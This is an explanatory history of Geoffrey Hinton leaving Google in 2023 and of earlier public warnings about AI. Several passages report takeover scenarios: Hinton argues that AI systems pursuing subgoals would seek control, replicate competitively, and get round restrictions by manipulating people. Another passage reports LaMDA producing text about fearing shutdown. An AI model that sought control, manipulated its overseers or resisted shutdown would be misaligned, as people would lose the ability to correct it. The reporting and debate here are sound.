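# Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google in May 2023 as a media event

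## Geoffrey Hinton before he left Google

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that he had left Google after a decade there so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. It also reported that a part of him regretted his life's work. News organisations in many countries picked up the story. Others had been giving much the same warning for years, and Hinton had said something close to it on American television five weeks earlier, while still at Google. The resignation is therefore a useful case for studying why only some warnings reach the public.

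The gravest danger Hinton spoke of is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed millions, but from which societies recovered, would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. His resignation was a "media event" in the loose sense that its public importance came mainly from how widely the press reported it. Without that coverage, the departure of a 75-year-old from a part-time job would have concerned few people besides his colleagues. It was not a media event in the stricter sense used by scholars of broadcasting, who mean a planned, ceremonial occasion shown live on television, such as a coronation.

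### Neural networks and the sale to Google

Hinton took up neural networks in 1972, as a graduate student at the University of Edinburgh. Few researchers believed in the idea at the time, according to *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Cade Metz, 2023), the New York Times article that broke the news of his resignation.

A neural network is a mathematical system that learns a skill from data. It consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that represents its strength. To train a network to recognise dogs, engineers feed it a photograph as numbers. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by the weights of their connections, adds them up and passes a result to the next layer, until the last layer produces a guess. A training program then compares the guess with the right answer, works out how much each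 weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After many photographs the guesses become good, although nobody has written a rule for what a dog looks like. The usual method for tracing the error back through the layers is backpropagation, which Hinton helped to popularise in a 1986 paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams. Deep learning uses networks with many layers.

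Hinton modeled his neural networks on the brain. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, a New Yorker profile from November 2023, describes how connections among the brain's some eighty billion neurons strengthen or fade with every thought. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton recalled that he was already arguing in the early 1980s that a network should represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units. Present-day chatbots still represent words this way.

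He left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada in the same decade because he was reluctant to take money from the Defense Department, which paid for most AI research in the United States. Metz describes him as deeply opposed to what Hinton calls "robot soldiers", and he repeated this objection in most of what he said about the dangers of AI before 2023.

For decades the networks performed poorly because computers were slow and data scarce. After 2010, researchers had large collections of digital images to train on and cheap video-game processors that suited the arithmetic. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a network that learned from photographs to identify common objects such as flowers, dogs and cars. It won that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest in which programs label pictures from a large database. The three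 "soundly defeated" the best computer-vision methods of the day, according to Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*. Progress was then quick, and by 2015 Google's network had an error rate of 4.8 per cent on a common ImageNet test, against five per cent for people, according to *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Raffi Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

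The three Toronto researchers formed a company, DNNresearch, which had no products and no other employees, and auctioned it in December 2012. Metz (2021), in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, writes that the sale took place in a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, where Hinton had gone for a conference. Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind, then a two-year-old London start-up, all bid. According to the copy of the article at Technology Times, they emailed their offers in rounds at an hour that Hinton set each day, and he hid each bidder's identity from the others. Google won, paying $44 million, according to the Times.

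Hinton began working part-time for Google in 2013 and kept his ties to the university. By 2021 he was a vice-president and engineering fellow with offices in California and Toronto, according to *U of T deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton receives honorary degree* (University of Toronto, 2021). Sutskever became chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In 2018 Hinton shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. When he resigned in May 2023, the press used his nickname to introduce him. He did not win the Nobel Prize until 2024.

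### The "godfather" label

It is unclear who first called Hinton a godfather. Several early uses in print refer to deep learning, not to AI as a whole. The Canadian magazine Maclean's used the phrase "godfather" of deep learning in a headline in March 2016, and the University of Toronto's news service used it in November 2017. The writer Martin Ford, introducing a 2018 interview with Hinton, said he was "sometimes known as the Godfather of Deep Learning". The University of Toronto also reported that Hinton had told the Daily Telegraph the title left him "slightly embarrassed".

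By March 2023 American television was using a broader title for Hinton. CBS (2023) called him "a godfather of artificial intelligence" on air, and the accompanying news text changed "a" to "the". *Geoffrey Hinton, alumnus Nick Frosst discuss impact and potential of new AI* (2023), published by his own department at the University of Toronto two days after the broadcast, still used "Godfather of deep learning". The Times then put "The godfather of AI" in the headline of its resignation story. There may well be earlier uses of the broader title. To a reader who knows nothing of the field, it makes Hinton sound like the man responsible for the technology in the news rather than an eminent specialist.

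### What he said about danger, 2015 to 2021

In 2015 Hinton gave the keynote at an AI conference at the Royal Society in London. Khatchadourian found him there talking with Bostrom, who had recently published a book on machines that escape human control. Hinton said he did not expect AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070," and added, "I am in the camp that is hopeless." Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good. Hinton replied that political systems would "use it to terrorize people." When asked why he was doing the research, he said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

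That last word, "sweet", reminded Khatchadourian of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the American atomic bomb project. Oppenheimer had said that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue about its use only after the technical success. Khatchadourian made the comparison himself in the 2015 article, but Metz's article eight years later reported that Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, and that he had since stopped. Metz doesn't say when or where Hinton did this. In the talk with Bostrom, which can be tied to a specific occasion, Hinton says "sweet" without mentioning Oppenheimer.

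Khatchadourian also asked him that day whether anyone could control an AI. Hinton answered that this was like asking whether a child can control his parents. Biology lets a baby control its mother, he said, but otherwise the less intelligent have no "good track record" of controlling the more intelligent. So the argument that alarmed readers in 2023 was already in print in 2015. It had no urgency then, because Hinton thought such machines were at least 55 years away. That was late even among his peers. In a poll of AI researchers that Bostrom had run, the median answer gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050.

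In 2021 Hinton told graduating students at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay that rapid progress in AI would transform society and that "not all of the effects are going to be good". He said AI would help medicine but would also create openings for lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. He found these weapons "much more immediate and much more terrifying than the prospect of robots taking over", and he thought a takeover was still "a very long way off". The Daily Times, a Pakistani newspaper, quoted these remarks in its report of his resignation. In September 2021 he spoke at a summit held by Times Higher Education, the British magazine for universities. The magazine's article *Tech without humanities ‘ends in situations like that of Uighurs’* (2021) reports that he attacked "obscene" military uses of technology and cited China's treatment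 of its Uighur minority as a result of innovation without the humanities.

In all of these statements, the immediate danger is what governments will do with AI. His 2017 call for an international ban on autonomous weapons also fits this pattern. He treated machines slipping out of control as a real possibility, but for some later generation. A reader in 2021 would not have counted him among the campaigners on existential risk.

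### The change of mind and the CBS interview

By his own account, Hinton changed his views because of the performance of large language models, the networks that learn from huge amounts of digital text. When Google, OpenAI and others began to build them, around 2018, he thought them powerful but inferior to the way people handle language. In 2022 Google and OpenAI trained systems on far more data, and he came to suspect, as he told Metz, that what happens inside them is "actually a lot better than what is going on in the brain". A second reason came out of his work at Google. In an interview excerpt on the notes page *Geoffrey Hinton*, he says that he began to see how great the advantage of digital language models was while trying to design analog ones, which would use much less power. Thousands of copies of a digital network, all with the same weights, can each study different data and then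 share what they have learned. People have to pass on what they know slowly, by talking and showing. The University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* also gives this unexpected advantage as a reason for his alarm. In early May 2023, in a report carried by Fortune (2023), he said "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people. Much later he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that he had been "quite slow to understand some of the risks", according to a transcript at The Singju Post. These are Hinton's own explanations, mostly given after the event. They agree with the earlier record on one point, that his estimate of when machines would become more intelligent than people changed far more than his opinion of whether people could control such machines.

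Hinton had publicly changed his view of AI before he resigned. Brook Silva-Braga of CBS interviewed him in Toronto on 1 March 2023, according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2023), about two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. CBS broadcast the interview on 25 March. Hinton said that until quite recently he had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, but now thought "it may be 20 years or less". Some people predicted five years, which he would not completely rule out. He said computers might be close to having ideas for improving themselves and "we have to think hard about how you control that", according to the CBS News text that News On 6 published as *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past And Potential Of AI* (2023).

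Nearly 28 minutes into the recording, Silva-Braga asked Hinton for the chances of AI "just wiping out humanity", and told him that he could laugh the question off. Hinton put the figure between 0 and 100 per cent, laughed, and went on, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." He said sensible people would try to develop AI so that it did not happen, but he worried about a political system that needed everybody to be sensible. Just before this, he had said that Vladimir Putin would use autonomous weapons at once if he had them. *CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton published March 25th, 2023* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong that has the full exchange, concludes that Hinton seemed more afraid of bad actors with AI than of well-meaning developers who lose control of it, and that the interview was not very strong evidence of his views either way.

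Hinton was not quite consistent about how far off he had previously thought advanced AI was. In March 2023 he said he had thought it was 20 to 50 years away, while in the Times interview in May he said "30 to 50 years or even longer away". In 2015 he had said 2070 at the earliest. He had changed his mind by every account, but the change sounds bigger in the May version than in the March one.

It is hard to say how many people noticed the CBS interview, since there seems to be no audience figure or count of articles about it. The LessWrong author had seen several people sharing news stories about the "not inconceivable" remark within two days, often without its context. CBS's own text mentioned extinction only after misinformation, jobs and an assurance from Nick Frosst, a former student of Hinton's and co-founder of the AI company Cohere, that the technology was not close to general intelligence.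 The University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* (2023) led with Hinton's comparison of AI to the industrial revolution, electricity and the wheel. On Scanalyst, a small discussion forum, one member in the thread *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) called Hinton's view "quite sensible" and found Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who warns of existential risk, "a bit unhinged" by contrast. After the resignation, another post there opened with "What a difference a month makes!" The March remark also resurfaced then, when a reader at The Bulwark, an American political site, posted it beside a link to CNBC's story about Hinton leaving Google.

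Hinton's message was nearly the same in both interviews, but they differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of his resignation. In March he was hedging and laughing, deep into a long conversation for a Saturday morning programme, and at least one attentive viewer came away reassured. In May he was giving the New York Times a reason for quitting his job. In the weeks between, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development had made the subject news in its own right.

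## Warnings about AI from 2014 to April 2023

The open letter followed nine years of public warnings about AI, most of which the press had reported. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) gives a rough count of the coverage. On 8 June 2023, Nerlich searched Nexis, a database of news articles, for items that mentioned AI together with "existential risk", and found more than 2,000 in English since 2005. About 200 came from British newspapers, the first in 2007, an average of roughly a dozen a year. Her graph of the English-language total turns upwards around 2017 or 2018, about five years before Hinton left Google.

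Nerlich gives no yearly figures, and her search included the five weeks after the resignation, so it's impossible to say how many of the articles were published before it. The search was also limited to articles containing the phrase "existential risk", so it would have missed most reporting on AI and racial bias. It would also have missed any article that quoted Elon Musk's most famous warning, about an "existential threat", but didn't use the search phrase.

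*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examined thirty years of New York Times articles and found that discussion of AI had increased sharply since 2009. The discussion had always been more optimistic than pessimistic, but worry about losing control of AI had grown in the most recent years.

### Bostrom, Hawking and Musk in 2014

On 1 May 2014, nine years to the day before the Times reported Hinton's resignation, the British newspaper The Independent published a short article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI. Prompted by the Johnny Depp film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, they argued that no law of physics stops matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that a machine cleverer than people could keep redesigning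 itself. They wrote that the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on whether anyone could. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem. The headline named Hawking, the most famous of the four, but not the other three, including Russell, the only professor of computer science among them.

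Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Its central idea is the "intelligence explosion", in which an AI gains the ability to improve itself and soon far exceeds human intelligence. Bostrom sometimes compares people with gorillas, which are close to extinction because a related species became more intelligent. Khatchadourian calls the book a Times best-seller, though Wikipedia's article on it puts it 17th on the newspaper's list of science books for August 2014. Its readers included Musk, the head of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, who made headlines that month by writing on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates recommended the book the following spring.

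Musk made his best-known remark on 24 October 2014, at an aerospace conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He was answering a question from the audience, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He said that if he had to guess, humanity's biggest existential threat was probably AI, and he compared its developers to a man who summons a demon and is sure he can control it. Time's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014) reported that Musk had called for an international regulatory framework. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives a fuller and milder quotation, with hesitation that Time's version left out. In it, Musk is "increasingly inclined to think" that there should be some oversight, "maybe" at the national and international level. The Christian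 Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* likened Musk to the comic-book inventor Iron Man and said that when such a pioneer worries, "the world listens".

On 2 December 2014, a BBC interviewer asked Stephen Hawking about his new speech system, which used a simple form of AI to predict his next word. Hawking replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because people evolve too slowly to compete with machines that redesign themselves. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the maker of a chatbot, who expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time". Hawking's warning took up only a few sentences of the interview, but by the next morning RNZ had reported it in New Zealand, in *AI could be a 'threat to mankind'* (2014).

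The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) describes the media as "buzzing" with concerns about AI that December. A blog post, *The Future Threat of AI* (2014), predicted that the names of Hawking and Musk would distract people only "for a day or two". Bostrom told reporters that month that the threat was not immediate, which gave editors little reason to return to the story the following week.

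The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, complained in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) of warnings from people "in tech but not AI" and told everyone to relax. Deep learning could recognize pictures of cats, he argued, but this gave a machine no idea of what a cat is and no goals of its own. A malevolent AI would need both goals and a deep understanding of people, and he thought that was probably centuries away. The Roomba could not tell a person from a chair leg. He also cited an analysis of 95 predictions made since 1950, in which experts had done no better than anyone else and had tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Hinton's estimate of "20 years or less" in March 2023 is close to that range.

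Other researchers were more dismissive. Khatchadourian quotes Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI institute in Seattle, on the public's "Frankenstein complex", and another leading researcher who worried about the matter no more than about overpopulation on Mars. Jaron Lanier of Microsoft thought the whole idea was religion. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, argued that the debate had turned into a vote on what people associated with the word "AI". People who thought of killer robots saw the researchers as mad scientists, while those who spent the day testing image software saw Bostrom and Hawking as naïve technophobes.

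Brooks's point about credentials was fair when applied to a physicist, a philosopher and the head of a car company. It did not apply to Russell, but few readers would have known from the headline that he was involved. A founder of deep learning could have answered Brooks's technical point, that deep learning was too narrow to lead to anything dangerous, with more authority than Hawking. But Hinton would have been little help in 2014, because he too thought dangerous machines were decades away.

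Coverage continued after the interviews stopped. Nerlich found that British newspapers mentioned Musk more often from 2015 on, alongside Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees. *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources*, the Oxford Martin School's summary of a 2018 Reuters Institute study of six British news outlets, reports that 12 per cent of articles on AI referred to Musk. A third relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as on academics, and almost 60 per cent were about new products and announcements. Readers therefore continued to hear that AI might be an existential threat, chiefly from the businessman Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI in 2015, but they heard less about the reasons. Alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that match human values, is the main subject of Bostrom's book, yet Nerlich, who studies how people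 talk about science, wrote in June 2023 that she had known the word only in connection with car tyres until she began her survey.

### Gebru, Mitchell and Lemoine at Google

The warnings from inside Google between 2020 and 2022 were about different dangers. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru was already known for a study with Joy Buolamwini which showed that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with light-skinned men.

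In 2020 she and five colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. The paper argued that a language model strings words together according to how often they occur together in its training text, without any grasp of meaning, much as a parrot repeats sounds. It warned that this text is full of prejudice and too vast for anyone to check, and that readers mistake fluent sentences for thought. As an example, it cited the arrest of a Palestinian man in Israel after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". It also criticised the energy that training consumes and the ease of producing disinformation, but it did not mention extinction.

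Google's managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of the authors who worked for the company, which meant everyone except the linguist Emily Bender. She offered to take her name off if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how. Otherwise, she wrote, she would discuss a date for leaving. She also sent colleagues an email accusing Google of silencing marginalised voices. In December 2020 Google ended her employment at once and said it was accepting her resignation. Gebru says she never resigned and Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, defended the decision by saying the paper ignored recent work on reducing the bias and energy use that it criticised.

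About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 academics and other supporters signed a letter protesting Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, and nine members of Congress wrote to the company asking for an explanation. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered an investigation that lasted months. Nature named Gebru one of ten people who shaped science in 2021, and Time listed her among the most influential people of 2022. But the changes Google announced concerned how certain employees leave, how papers on sensitive subjects are reviewed and how diversity goals are reported. They responded to the dispute about censorship and the treatment of a Black woman in a technology company, but not to the main question of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper at the center of the dispute, which was whether language models were already too big. Google presented a new language model,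 LaMDA, in May 2021.

Mitchell had also left by then. She had criticised Google on Twitter for its treatment of Gebru and, according to press reports, had used automated scripts to search company files for evidence of it. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, saying that she had moved confidential documents out of the company. The published paper lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The press mostly covered her dismissal as a continuation of the Gebru affair.

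Blake Lemoine worked on responsible AI in another part of Google. In the autumn of 2021 he began testing LaMDA for hateful or discriminatory language, and the conversations convinced him that it was sentient. In one conversation, the model produced text about a deep fear of being turned off. Lemoine told his managers what he believed, looked for a lawyer to represent LaMDA, and gave documents to the office of a US senator. Google put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality. The Washington Post published his story on 11 June 2022, and Lemoine put an edited transcript of the conversations online.

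The story spread widely, and almost no experts agreed with Lemoine. Google said that its ethicists and engineers had reviewed his claim and found no evidence for it. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI companies, called it "nonsense on stilts". A language model trained on human writing, including science fiction about frightened robots, will write like a frightened robot if the conversation leads that way, so the transcript could not show that the chatbot was sentient. Google dismissed Lemoine in July. He had also told the Post that perhaps Google's staff should not make all the choices about such a technology. This was a serious point about power, but it was overshadowed by the question of whether the chatbot had a soul.

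Gebru and Mitchell replied in the same newspaper within a week that they had warned Google about people seeing a mind behind fluent text. Lemoine, a trained engineer, had become an example of the harm their paper described. The two warnings from inside Google contradicted each other, and neither was about machines taking control.

### The letters of March and April 2023

The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is Tegmark. It is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They asked whether people should automate even fulfilling jobs, develop minds that might one day replace humans, or let machines flood the news with propaganda. The first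 footnote cites both *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, so the drafters evidently hoped to bring the two kinds of warning together.

Newspapers reported the letter a week later, on 29 March, when it had more than 1,000 signatures. CBS had broadcast its interview with Hinton during that week. The letter was front-page news, and the number of signatures later passed 30,000. The headlines in both the New York Times and the Guardian began with Elon Musk, who had talked about demons in 2014. But eminent scientists in Hinton's own field had also signed the letter, a month before he resigned. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and had as good a claim to be called a founder of deep learning; John Hopfield, a pioneer of neural networks who would share the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hinton; and Russell.

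Musk's signature also made the letter easier to attack. He had helped found OpenAI and then fallen out with it, and in April the press discovered that he had registered a new AI company in Nevada on 9 March. The letter's demand for a six-month pause at the leading laboratory could therefore look like a way to help his own company catch up. Some of the early signatures turned out to be fake, which gave critics another reason to distrust the letter.

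Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the letter. Gebru and her co-authors, whose paper the letter cited, objected that it focused on an imaginary future and ignored the harm that companies were doing to people now. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Gates did not think that asking one group to pause would solve anything. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman called it virtue signalling. Some engineers who shared the signatories' worries thought a pause could not be enforced because nobody could check what a company was training.

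The letter had some effect on politics. On 17 April twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on AI legislation called for an international summit. They found some of the letter's statements too alarmist but agreed with its core message that AI needed urgent political attention. Two days earlier the Financial Times had run a long article by Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies who had signed the letter, about the race to what it called "God-like AI". However, no leading company announced a pause during the six months.

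Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had worked on the problem for about twenty years, refused to sign because he thought the letter was too weak. Time published his reasons on 29 March. He expected that building an AI much more intelligent than people, under anything like present conditions, would kill everyone on Earth. He argued that nobody knows how to make such a system care about human life, that a system that doesn't care will use the world's matter for something else, and that researchers will not get a second attempt. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and said states should be willing to enforce it by bombing a data centre that broke the rules.

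Yudkowsky's article in Time was the most extreme of the warnings. At the White House press briefing the next day, a Fox News reporter read out its line about everyone dying and asked the press secretary whether she agreed that it did not sound good. People in the room laughed, and she answered with a general statement about the administration's work on AI. Elsewhere, much of the argument about the article concerned air strikes, which took up very little of the text. Yudkowsky had once wanted to build superintelligent AI as fast as possible, but he changed his mind in the early 2000s. He did not mention this in the article, so most readers assumed he had always believed that the world would end.

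The mildest of these warnings came a week after Yudkowsky's article. On 5 April, nineteen current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society founded in 1979, published a letter. They included Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who had earlier measured optimism in the Times's coverage of AI. The signatories praised what AI could do for medicine, education and the climate, then listed concerns about errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, new tools for bad actors and effects on jobs. They recommended more research and wider cooperation, but did not ask for a pause or mention extinction.

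As a group, the letter's signatories knew far more about AI than the people who had made headlines in 2014. The letter appears to have received only a fraction of the attention given to the pause letter, though there seems to be no count of the coverage. This is hardly surprising, since nobody had resigned, nobody disagreed with anyone by name, and the letter contained little that readers would not already expect from a learned society. Metz mentioned both letters a month later in his article about Hinton, who had signed neither.

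### The warnings compared

Metz had also co-written the New York Times reports on Gebru's exit, Lemoine's suspension and the pause letter, so access to the newspaper was not Hinton's advantage over these earlier speakers. The table sets out some ways in which they did differ. An "insider" is someone who worked for a company building the kind of system he or she warned about, and "change of mind" counts only if the speaker made it part of the warning. None of the earlier speakers who warned of extinction had lost a job or given one up to do so.

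| Warning | Insider or outsider | Change of mind | Visible cost | Triggering event | Main harm named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Outsider, philosopher | No | None | His book | Extinction |
| Hawking, 2014 | Outsider, physicist | No | None | A film; his new speech system | Machines superseding people |
| Musk, 2014 | Outsider, technology investor | No | None | Bostrom's book; a question at MIT | Loss of control |
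| Gebru, 2020 | Insider, Google | No | Lost her job | Google's objection to a paper | Bias, disinformation, energy use |
| Mitchell, 2021 | Insider, Google | No | Lost her job | Gebru's exit | As for Gebru |
| Lemoine, 2022 | Insider, Google | In part: persuaded by his own tests | Suspended, then dismissed | Conversations with LaMDA | Wrong done to a sentient model |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Mostly outsiders, some leading AI scientists | No | None for most | Release of GPT-4 | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control |
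| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Outsider, AI safety researcher | Yes, but long before and not mentioned | None | The pause letter | Death of everyone |
| 19 AAAI leaders, April 2023 | Mixed: academics and some company scientists | No | None | Debate after GPT-4 | Errors, bias, privacy, misuse, jobs |

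## The New York Times interview and Hinton's correction

Hinton probably gave Google notice in April 2023, around the time of the two open letters that he had not signed. Metz, writing on 1 May, said that Hinton had told the company "last month", and Firstpost, an Indian news site, repeated this. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* gives March, but its date comes from the same Times article and is probably a miscount. March could only be right if Metz wrote the sentence in April and nobody at the Times updated it.

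The rest of the sequence is more certain. A Times photographer took Hinton's picture at his home in Toronto on Monday 24 April, and Metz interviewed him there that week. On Thursday 27 April Hinton spoke by phone with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, but he would not discuss the details in public. He left the company at the end of the month, as he later told the University of Edinburgh. The Times published its story on Monday 1 May.

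By then Hinton was at a house he has in north London. In *The godfather of AI*, an interview for the British weekly the Spectator, Lazarus (2023) writes that the Times announced the departure ten minutes before the two men met. Hinton was also due to speak that Wednesday at EmTech Digital, a conference run by the magazine MIT Technology Review. So the news did not catch him unprepared, and his conversation with Lazarus is a second record of what he thought that day, useful for checking the first.

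Most references to the article give its headline as "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead". The headline probably never changed, although the article's web address contains the word "quits". By 10.19 on Monday morning, New York time, Hasnain (2023) had copied the headline with "Leaves" into *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, a post on a personal link blog. We Count's *"The Godfather of A.I." Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, a Canadian catalogue entry, shows the same headline beside the address with "quits" in it. The address also contains an odd description of Hinton, "chatbot engineer", which looks like a working label from the newsroom. The Times may have used "Quits" in the headline for a few minutes before anyone copied it, but there is no sign that it did.

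### Metz's article

Metz paraphrased many of Hinton's views. The table follows the article in order, omits the passages about Hinton's career, and separates direct quotations from Metz's paraphrases and own statements.

| Subject | Metz's wording, summarised | Hinton's quoted words |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving | Hinton quit so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI | None |
| Regret | A part of him, he said, now regrets his life's work | "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" |
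| Change of role | From AI groundbreaker to "doomsayer" | None |
| Misuse | None | "hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors from using it" |
| Speed of progress | AI systems become more dangerous as companies improve them | "Take the difference and propagate it forwards. That's scary." |
| Google and Microsoft | Their competition might be impossible to stop | Google was a "proper steward" until the previous year |
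| False content | False photos, videos and text will flood the internet | People will "not be able to know what is true anymore" |
| Jobs | Chatbots could replace paralegals, personal assistants and translators | "It takes away the drudge work" |
| Threat to humanity | AI systems learn unexpected behaviour, and people may let them run code that they have written themselves | None |
| Autonomous weapons | He fears the day when killer robots become real | None |
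| Machines smarter than people | None | "I thought it was way off" |
| Control | Global regulation may be impossible, so leading scientists should work together on control | Companies should not scale up "until they have understood whether they can control it" |
| Oppenheimer | He no longer repeats the "technically sweet" remark | His old paraphrase of Oppenheimer |

The word "doomsayer" and the phrase about regretting a life's work are Metz's. He attributes the regret to Hinton with "he said", but without quotation marks, and the quotation that follows is an excuse with which Hinton consoles himself. That he needed consoling is evidence of some unease, but it doesn't show how strong the regret was or what he regretted. He might have been thinking of misuse, the race between companies or the threat to humanity. Fortune (2023) linked the regret to misuse. It also omitted the words "a part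 of him", as did several other outlets.

Extinction takes up little of the article. Near the top, Metz writes that the industry's biggest worriers think AI could be a risk to humanity "somewhere down the line". Hinton's own view of that risk comes much later, after the passages on false content and jobs, in a few short paragraphs that also cover autonomous weapons. Metz gives no probability and doesn't describe how people might die out. He reports that many other experts, including many of Hinton's students and colleagues, call the threat hypothetical. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction gave a rise in disinformation and misinformation as its only example when it summed up the risks that Hinton had resigned to discuss.

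Metz described the threat as software that behaves unexpectedly and runs its own code. That might cause accidents, but it isn't obvious why it would endanger everybody. Hinton gave Lazarus the missing step on the day the article came out. An AI system works more efficiently if it can set itself smaller goals on the way to its main one, so people will give it that ability. More control makes almost any goal easier to reach, so a system that is good at choosing smaller goals is likely to try to gain control, even if nobody designed it to seek power. Hinton compared this to a baby who keeps dropping a spoon to make his mother pick it up. He also argued from evolution that if several such systems existed, the one that made the most copies of itself would displace the rest, and he saw no clear reason why being nice to people would help it do that.

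Lazarus asked whether people could simply unplug a dangerous system. Hinton smiled and joked, paraphrasing the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that he gave CNN a more serious answer around the same time, saying that an AI could get around its restrictions by manipulating people. It would have learned this skill from how people manipulate each other. He didn't claim to know that any of this would happen. He told Lazarus that nobody knew whether a household robot much smarter than its owner would keep obeying.

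Hinton was also blunter about the odds in London that afternoon than he appears in Metz's Times article, which gives no figure. He told Lazarus that he had always "kind of ignored" the threat of AI wiping out humanity and now thought there was "a significant chance of that". He did not want to give a number. When Lazarus pressed him, he offered what he called a very sloppy version of an idea from the philosopher Blaise Pascal, that someone with two alternatives and very little understanding of the situation should say 50 per cent. This rule expresses ignorance, and its result depends on how one divides up the possibilities, so three outcomes would give a third each. In a June 2025 interview with Steven Bartlett, published by The Singju Post, Hinton said 10 to 20 per cent and called it a gut feeling.

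Metz ends the article with Oppenheimer's remark about what is "technically sweet", which Hinton used to paraphrase, and adds, "He does not say that anymore." The ending is effective because it shows that Hinton had given up an old justification for his work, but he still held to another, the "normal excuse" quoted near the top of the article.

### The tweet and Google's reply

Hinton objected on Twitter the same day that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", which had "acted very responsibly". He did not object to the article's mention of his regret or to the word "doomsayer". When someone called the New York Times garbage, he softened his criticism in two more tweets. "Maybe I over-reacted," he wrote. He said the paper had great reporters and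 he was "just correcting a nuance".

Hinton did not point to a false statement in the article. Metz wrote that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit his job, and a reader could easily conclude that he had quit in order to do so. According to the IET, the British engineering institution, many people at first took the news as criticism of his employer. Its commentator added that this was not a repeat of the Gebru and Mitchell affair. Hinton had no dispute with Google over its conduct.

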